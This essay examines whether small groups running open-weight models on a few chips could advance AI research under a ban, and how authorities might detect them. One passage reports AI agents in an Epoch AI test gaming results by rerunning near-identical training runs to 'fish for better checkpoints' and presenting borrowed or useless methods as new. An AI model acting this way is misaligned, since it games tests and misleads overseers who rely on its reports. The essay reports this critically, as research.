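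Users of closed models also face restrictions. Kirgis and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Someone who has a model's weights can often train such limits out of it.

If open models remain months behind closed ones, tests of closed models this year are a rough guide to what anyone will be able to download next year. The difference on Terminal-Bench 4 suggests, however, that open models may take longer to catch up on hard tasks.

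### What it takes to run a large open-weight model

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at one terabyte. To run such a model at a useful speed, its owner must fit all the weights into the chips' own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). Providers usually rent H100s in servers of eight, so the owner would rent two servers, or 16 chips. That leaves 280 gigabytes for working memory, which stores data about the text the model is processing.

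Renting 16 chips for 24 hours a day at $3 per chip-hour costs $1,152 a day, or about $35,000 a month. Rental prices vary, and the daily cost would be $768 at $2 per chip-hour and $1,536 at $4.

Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion weights according to Cognition. At four bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. They would need 18 H100s, which in practice means three servers, at a total cost of $1,728 a day at the middle price. A single server of newer chips is enough, because eight of Nvidia's B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, hold about 2.3 terabytes.

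These sums are too large for most hobbyists to pay for long, but a funded start-up or a university group could manage them. The experiments may add very little to the cost, since autoresearch uses one chip. A cluster that holds the model can also serve many agents at once, so members of a collective could share it. They could also pay a hosting company for each piece of text the model processes, instead of renting chips to run it.

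Small models are cheaper still, and some groups now build them specifically for AI research. 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026) reports that the Chinese company 衔远科技 and Tsinghua University have released one such open model with 35 billion weights. A fourth-year undergraduate and a third-year doctoral student, both also researchers at the company, led the project. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on one H100.

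### Inventing a method

Agents are much worse at developing new methods than at tuning existing ones, even with the best closed models. Tuning starts from a working recipe and a score that somebody else has chosen, while a researcher developing a new method has to decide what to try, what would count as evidence, and when to give up.

Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access, and asked for a new technique that worked better. Sixteen chips would supply 3,000 GPU-hours in about eight days, so a small group could afford the same experiment.

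On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores after equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents also exaggerated their achievements. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups presented borrowed or useless mechanisms as new. A small group that relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up much of the time the agents were meant to save.

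The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so the difficulty went beyond coming up with the idea.

Kirgis and colleagues set a broader task, giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and each had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale of one to six, the papers got a two and a one, both clear rejections.

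The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the reviewers thought the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness failed in much the same ways, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

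These are small tests, covering one technique and two papers. The graders in the second test knew they were reading AI-written work, and some of its organisers openly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Still, the two groups found similar weaknesses using different tasks, and people had already solved both problems.

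Agents can find new methods when someone has already defined a numerical score for success. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. A program scored each method by how well the resulting model performed, and Anthropic reported that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. Anthropic is a large developer, however, so a small group might not be able to match its experiment.

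A small group can also supply the judgement its agents lack. A good doctoral student could choose the question and notice when a test is too weak, while an open-weight model does the coding and runs the experiments. On the evidence so far, this would produce much better research than leaving the agent alone for a week. It would also take more human work, and it might fall outside a ban that exempted research where a person approves each experiment.

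The speedrun has already shown that a method from a small experiment can improve very large models. In October 2024, people working on the speedrun developed Muon, an optimizer that cut its training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers later used Muon to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open-weight models of their day. By comparison, the agents' record in May 2026 saved 2% of the training steps.

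Karpathy expects agents to take over this route as well. Fortune (2026) reports that he told his followers a swarm of agents could tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". A small actor can already attempt the tuning with an open-weight model, but testing ideas at larger scales quickly takes a lot of compute. OpenRSI, an open research project with partners at several American universities, is building tests that resemble real model development. In one of them, agents try to improve the training of models with up to 2.5 billion weights, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3. A single attempt takes 18,432 H100-hours, or 24 days on 32 chips.

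## How much computing power it takes to develop new AI methods

The sceptics' second premise, that useful AI research fits on a few chips, has often been true. Researchers developed many of the techniques used in today's language models with less computing than eight modern chips can do in a month. Newer techniques have taken much more, though. Some of the most valuable ones also do little for small models, so a small group testing them on such models might see no reason to keep them.

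### What 36 methods cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because their developers had described the training in detail. All 36 methods concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, he added up the FLOP used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

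A small actor could rent a server with eight H100s. At 40% of top speed, it performs 8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, reaching 10²¹ FLOP in 3.6 days and about 8 × 10²¹ in 30 days. Renting it for 30 days at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $17,000. The table shows how long the same server would take for some of Barnett's examples.

| Method | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware used, in H100-equivalents | Time on eight H100s |
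|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | 3.5 hours |
| ZeRO (divides the memory load of training among chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 | Needs more chips |
| Chinchilla rule (balances model size against amount of text) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not reported | About a year |
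| FlashAttention (runs part of the Transformer faster) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 2.3 days |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.2 | 7 days |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not reported | 3.8 years |

Of the 36 methods on the full list, 24 took less than the server's monthly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Nine of those took almost none, mostly because they reach an identical result faster and so could be checked without training a whole model. But seven of the 24 used more hardware at once than eight H100s, if only briefly, and the hardware used for another three is unknown. Between 14 and 17 methods therefore fitted within both limits. Nearly all of the seven that exceeded the hardware limit are ways of splitting one model's training across many chips. A group with a single server would have little use for them,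 but an online collective trying to pool its members' hardware might find them useful.

Barnett considered two possible caps separately and found that each would have allowed about half the methods. One limited researchers to eight H100s. The other limited total computing to the level of GPT-2's training run, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s reach in about a week. He notes that these figures overstate the effect of a cap, since researchers could have used less computing or run their chips for longer. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal rules.

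### Rising requirements

The total FLOP used to develop a new method rose about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out the methods that took almost none. The speed of the hardware rose about 2.1-fold a year, while the computing that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. Seven of the eight methods on the list from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would occupy the eight-chip server for over seven months. Barnett projects that if the trends continue, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Eight chips would need ten years to perform that many operations, and 32 chips would need two and a half.

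The amount of computing power used may partly reflect what researchers had, whether or not they needed it. Barnett found that teams with more hardware also used more FLOP, and seven of the eight methods from 2024 came from DeepSeek or Meta, which had thousands of chips. Some new methods still needed little computing power. DeepSeek developed a way of balancing the load among a model's sub-networks with under 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or ten days on eight H100s.

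### What the estimates leave out

Barnett could count only published experiments, and failed attempts can use most of the computing power, as they did for Karpathy's agent. If a team ran ten failed experiments of the same size for every published one, developing the Transformer on eight H100s would take a day and a half instead of 3.5 hours, and developing grouped-query attention would take eleven weeks instead of one. The older methods would still be affordable to develop, but many of the recent ones would not.

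The estimates also exclude most of the work of testing whether a method still helps on a large model, which can take far more computing than the original experiments. A small actor can publish an idea and leave that testing to a large developer, as the speedrun contestants did with Muon. If a ban stopped large developers from testing such ideas, small groups could no longer rely on them for this work.

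The list omits the many methods that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, which may have taken more computing power to develop. It also omits post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and solve problems. When Barnett wrote, post-training generally used much less computing power than pretraining, though he warned that this might not last. Its methods may therefore have taken less computing power to develop.

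### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

A simple count of methods gives one that saves little computing the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much computing individual methods save and attributes most of the progress to two changes.

Anson Ho and others had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team, based at MIT, looked for the sources of that gain. In each ablation experiment, they replaced one component of a small modern Transformer with an older version and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The team also compared the Transformer with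 the LSTM, the main earlier design for language models. Multiplying the separate savings suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold because the savings overlapped. Even with other researchers' estimates for methods the team had not tested, the total improvement was below 100-fold.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. In both designs, the error above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of the computing used, with an exponent of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. At equal error, the factor by which the Transformer reduces computing therefore grows with the LSTM's computing raised to the power of 0.28 (1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093). That factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing (10^0.28 ≈ 1.9).

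In the experiments, the Transformer's saving in computing power rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers set a higher standard of accuracy. They extrapolated the saving to 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The Transformer is therefore scale-dependent, meaning its benefit changes with the size of the training run.

The Chinchilla rule was the other major change whose benefit depends on scale. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others recommended using most of any extra computing power for a bigger model. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion, which is the Chinchilla rule. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but at the scale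 of 2023 training runs, the newer rule reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7.

Together, all the other methods in the calculation cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2.6, which brings the total reduction to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that reduction. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain would have been perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

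These totals are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Ho objects that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis shows that changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still matched their measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the gain in each case. Ho also attributes much of recent progress to better training data, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training runs.

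### Whether small tests can find large gains

A group with a few chips may discard a method that would help a large model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent methods can look modest in small tests, and that some might make small models worse. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) observed this when they trained small language models at two sizes. Methods that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined saving in computing power of up to 3.5-fold. Methods that they expected to depend on scale harmed the smaller models and neither helped nor harmed the larger ones much. Karpathy's autoresearch, which uses five-minute tests, would automatically discard such a method.

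Small tests can also make a bad idea look good. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of data filtering, which removes poor text before training. According to one study it cites, filtering helps when computing power is scarce, but with enough computing power it is best to keep all the text.

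But a benefit that grows with scale may already be visible on a few chips. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight P100s, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, and their design matched or beat its rivals at translation. Forethought cites an estimate that a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's sub-networks for each token, cuts the computing power needed 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, though other estimates are much lower. Eight H100s can perform that much computation in about nine hours. The Chinchilla rule would have been far harder to find at that scale, because it and Kaplan's rule give nearly the same results there.

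Researchers can also train models at several small sizes, fit a curve to the results and project it to larger sizes, as Gundlach's team did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that projections from very small scales are already possible and that further research could plausibly improve them. But it describes the evidence as mixed on whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. Such projections can also be wrong. Kaplan's rule was projected from smaller runs too, and it proved wrong for larger ones.

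### Whether ingenuity can replace computing

Good agents might make up for scarce chips by choosing their experiments more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is well above one, extra researchers can largely make up for missing computing power, but if it is zero, they achieve nothing unless computing power also increases.

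Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they treated all research computing alike, they got 2.58. When they counted experiments near the size of a frontier training run, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could not say which of the two models was right. They had only 27 observations, one per company and year, and assumed that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training.

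If near-frontier experiments are essential, small actors are at a serious disadvantage. Whitfill and Wu use the example of researchers predicting the results of a frontier run from an experiment a thousandth of its size. A company with 50,000 H100s can perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the experiment would take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Eight H100s would need 19 months to run it, and 32 would need almost five months. Better agents could shorten this time only by finding a way to learn as much from a smaller experiment.

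In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that experiments near the frontier in scale are essential. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so researchers could run fewer and fewer of them, yet algorithms kept improving. He adds that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability, and that improving a model's harness may need no large experiments.

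Davidson has in mind a company with a large data centre and a huge workforce of AI researchers. A small actor is short of labour as well as computing power if its agents run on the same few chips as its experiments. A group with 16 H100s that uses them all to run a large open-weight model has none left for training. It could pay a hosting company to run the agents, but that would leave less money for experiments.

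*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often use a large part of their computing power for experiments. This suggests that they find small tests insufficient. But according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the extent to which computing power limits frontier research is not publicly established.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of progress. If that held down to eight chips, a company with 50,000 H100s would progress about 79 times as fast as a group with eight H100s and equally good agents, but would have 6,250 times as many chips. Small groups would then get more progress from each chip, but nobody has measured whether the relationship holds over such a range.

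Barnett also expects that under a strict cap on computing power, researchers would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and perhaps turn to methods that take little computing to develop. He thinks these methods might also be more useful for AI systems trained with less computing, which are the ones a small actor can build.

DeepSeek, whose access to chips the United States restricted, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta used 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as no better. This is encouraging for small groups, although DeepSeek was hardly a small group itself. Four of its five methods from 2024 on Barnett's list took around 10²³ FLOP each, and its chief executive still complained that the bans on advanced chips were holding the company back.

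### Research that fits on a few chips

A few chips are enough for work on harnesses and for much of the work on making AI software run faster. FlashAttention, for example, produces the same results as the code it replaced, so a small group could check its accuracy without training a large model.

Research on training data can also take little compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven training recipes with seven collections of text, all published between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the better recipes 3.7-fold. Their main comparison used 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. Running each once takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, or 13 hours on eight H100s, though they needed further runs to choose the settings. An agent could do much of this work, since it mostly involves training models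 on different texts and comparing their scores. But Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poorer text.

Small groups can do post-training because the publisher of an open-weight model has already paid for the pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes at a task, works badly on models too weak to succeed, but they can download one that is strong enough. Memory becomes the main limit. By a common rule of thumb, training all of a model's weights takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. A model with 35 billion weights needs 560 gigabytes, which just fits in the 640 gigabytes of eight H100s. Kimi K3 would need about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 560 H100s. Researchers can use much less memory by training only a small set of added weights, but they cannot then test methods that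 change the whole model.

Researchers with only a few chips cannot establish how best to divide a frontier model's computing budget between model size and training text, test software that coordinates hundreds of chips, or confirm that a new design keeps its advantage in the largest models. Training such models from scratch is even less feasible for them, although Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Eight H100s could repeat the original Transformer experiments in an afternoon, but DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, which would be about 40 years on the same eight chips.

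## How authorities could find small research projects

The sceptics' third premise, that the authorities cannot find AI research on a few chips, is nearly true if investigators look only at buildings and electricity use. Sales records, cloud accounts, publications and colleagues offer much better leads. Even after finding the chips, investigators would have to establish what the owner was doing with them, because none of the proposals forbids owning eight chips.

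### Buildings and electricity

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is easy to see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well detection methods work as data centres shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

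Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images also missed small sites. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the four below that, the smallest of which was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity bills are no more helpful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so a server with eight needs roughly 10 kilowatts. A customer using ten times as much would still look like any of millions of medium-sized businesses. AI chips can draw steady power day and night, which is unusual for an office but normal for refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges.

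### Sales records

Authorities have a better chance of tracking chips from the factory than of finding them after they are sold. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If governments tracked every new chip from these manufacturers to its buyer, they would only have to search for chips sold before the tracking began.

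Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, although nobody knows how many of these chips are in small clusters. These figures also leave out consumer graphics cards, which can run small experiments.

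Authorities may know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch has identified sites that house only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. Knowing the owner's name may be enough to find a university group's server, because the group buys through a purchasing office and an official could telephone the department to ask where the server is.

### The treaty draft's register

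MIRI's draft treaty, published in full with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would use such records to control AI chips. Any set of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility and monitored. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between them or work together on a job. An online collective that pooled 40 H100s across several countries would therefore exceed the limit, even if no member had more than two.

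Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners of small clusters could keep their chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

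Under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a university group with 32 H100s would have to register them, but a student with a server of eight would not. The limit would also prevent people from running a model as large as Kimi K3 on unregistered hardware, because 16 H100s don't have enough memory for it. Eight B300s do, but each is more than twice as fast as an H100, so together they would exceed the limit. Models of up to about a terabyte would still fit on unregistered hardware.

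Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because clusters get harder to find as they get smaller, and they expect even this limit to be challenging. They also expect registration to take longer than the treaty's deadline allows. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be registered on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. They do not expect single chips ever to be registered.

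They also rate how useful each search method is at different cluster sizes. For a government looking for 16-chip clusters on its own territory, they consider compulsory reporting, payments for handing in chips, sting operations and black-market monitoring very useful. They rate inspections, interviews and whistleblowers as somewhat useful. Satellites and power monitoring do not help at this size. For a single chip, they list no useful method.

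### What the treaty would leave unmonitored

The draft also sets limits on individual training runs. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it in advance, provide the code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would start at 10²³ FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the treaty, because governments cannot recall published weights but might still prevent people from greatly improving them.

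Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using fast low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. At that speed, they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days. At the precision common in training and 40% of top speed, reaching 10²² would take 18 days, 10²³ six months, and 10²⁴ five years. An unregistered cluster of this size could therefore cross two of the three thresholds within a year, in breach of the rules but with no inspector there to notice.

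Nobody would have to report a training run that used less than 10²² FLOP. The student's overnight experiment uses about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold. For at least two-thirds of the methods Barnett studied, every published experiment would also have been below the threshold.

Scher and colleagues think training on this scale probably poses little risk as long as the treaty also restricts research. But the research ban is hardest to enforce on the clusters the treaty leaves unmonitored. If small groups kept finding better methods there, the thresholds would gradually become less safe.

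The treaty gives authorities a second chance to catch such work. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would review the code. If a student's secret discovery turned up in a larger company's run, the inspectors might recognise it as new. They would then know that somebody had done forbidden research, though not necessarily who.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

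In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, one of the draft's authors, considers how governments could verify the research ban itself. He describes three kinds of violator: a secret government project with its own hidden data centres; an established company, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect, that is known to the authorities and generally obeys the law; and "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers", who may act out of conviction. If this last group makes any progress, he expects it to come slowly, through the contributions of many people, or from an entirely new approach to AI.

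Scher describes a cluster of about eight H100s as "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world, though he did not attempt a full analysis. This supports the sceptics, but finding every cluster is a very demanding standard. Tax inspectors catch some of the people who receive undeclared payments, even though they cannot find every payment.

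He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, according to what they target. The table sorts them by whether they could affect a small actor.

| Group | Could affect a small actor | Would usually miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones; interviews; search warrants; lie detection; sting operations | Leaders' public statements that secret projects are a serious offence |
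| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | Outreach to researchers; review of research plans; review before publication; tests of released models | Resident auditors; automated code review; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces; record-keeping; signed staff statements; checks on chip design; checks on chip factories |
| Use of declared chips (5) | All five, if the small actor rents chips in a monitored data centre | All five, if it uses its own unregistered chips |
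| Non-proliferation (3) | All three, by limiting which models, methods and data it can obtain | |

Oversight methods designed for declared organisations do not work well for small projects because they depend on a workplace and a staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A government could do the same at a few AI companies, but not at every site with an eight-chip server. It could ask university researchers to register their plans or submit papers for review, though this would mainly prevent accidental violations.

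Whistleblowers are more promising because several people may know about even a small project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could remain effective even if AI development were spread over fairly small clusters. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A share of the penalty would tempt few people to report a student with no money, so a programme aimed at small projects would probably need fixed rewards.

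But automation weakens this method. If agents do work that once took five colleagues, five fewer people could report it. Scher points out that AI systems are also very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Once they can do most of the research, a project may need only chips and one person willing to keep it secret.

Interviews are also hard to scale to small projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A government could plausibly interview the company staff and perhaps a sample of the conference attendees. But Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025, and any of them could be a hobbyist with a research agent.

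A search warrant can provide much stronger evidence, because research usually produces notes, code and records of experiments. But police need grounds for suspicion to get one, so warrants are more useful for confirming a violation than for discovering it. The treaty's inspections would be of little use against small groups, because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year, and both the United States and China must agree to each. National police forces would therefore have to do most of the investigating.

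### What cloud companies know

Many small actors rent their chips from cloud providers. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that these providers can already monitor how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government also require them to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

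In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether they were using American data centres to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines a company's "beneficial owners" as people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%. A similar rule could identify most of the start-ups and individuals who rent chips, but only if it also covered domestic customers.

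A more recent American rule applies to far larger users. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go to data centres providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. One H100 counts as 15,840 units in MIRI's draft, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

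Rules with thresholds create a further problem for cloud companies, which is that a customer might divide a large job among several accounts or providers so that no part of it reaches the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report to the authorities. Their proposed check has two stages:

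1. The provider measures each job's total operations, its speed and the rate at which its servers exchange data. If all three exceed set thresholds, it classifies the job as training. If only one or two do, it classifies the job as potential training.
2. The provider, or a central body to which providers report, adds up each customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold or the combined speed is too high, inspectors investigate.

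Seferis and Fist conclude that this method would catch every form of splitting they considered, except possibly future kinds of distributed training that need almost no communication. They reasoned through the cases but did not test the method on real cloud records, so they have no measured rates of detection or false alarms. They also assume that customers' identities are known, that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that those providers share information.

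The method is designed for frontier models and would give officials almost no information about small experiments. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from around 10²⁴ FLOP, to catch parts of a run that might total 10²⁶. The student's overnight experiment is ten thousand times too small to be flagged. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, that means about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, or the top speed of some 1,000 H100s.

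A government could lower these thresholds, but they would then cover much ordinary work. An eight-chip server reaches 10²² FLOP in about 36 days, so a threshold at that level would cover many companies that rent one for a few months. Authorities could not tell from billing records which companies were improving language models and which were training a system to read X-rays.

Someone would have to examine the work itself to tell banned AI research from other computing. Cloud companies generally do not collect customers' code and data, because doing so would violate customers' privacy. Companies that run AI models for customers are in a better position, since many already use automated classifiers to look for prohibited requests. Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list of prohibited uses without much difficulty. It would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring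 was complete, and inference needs so few chips that nearly every cluster would have to be included. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own server would have no provider to check its requests.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose a country knows the location of all 100,000 of its small clusters, and 100 of them are used for forbidden research. An automated test correctly flags 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,094 clusters, and 999 of those would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, and no existing test is known to be this accurate.

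| | Forbidden research | Permitted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags (8.7%) are correct, so the test flags more than ten innocent clusters for each guilty one. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent cluster in a thousand.

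Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed violations, which is reasonable when only a few companies can afford frontier training. With 20 such companies, a 1% false-alarm rate would lead to one mistaken investigation every five rounds of testing. With 100,000 clusters, the same rate would lead to about 1,000 in each round.

Investigators could narrow the list with a second test. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 90 clusters used for banned research and 10 used for legal work would remain. Real tests would probably share some errors. Both might flag a laboratory that legally trains hundreds of small models for medical imaging, because its chips would be doing much the same thing as those of a group improving language models. A different kind of evidence, such as a colleague's report or a published paper, would be more useful than a second measurement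 of the same chips.

A team of about 23 investigators could check all 1,094 flags in a year if each flag took one person a week. Most of the burden would fall on the 999 innocent groups, some of which would have to hand over unpublished research or explain to their university why investigators had contacted them.

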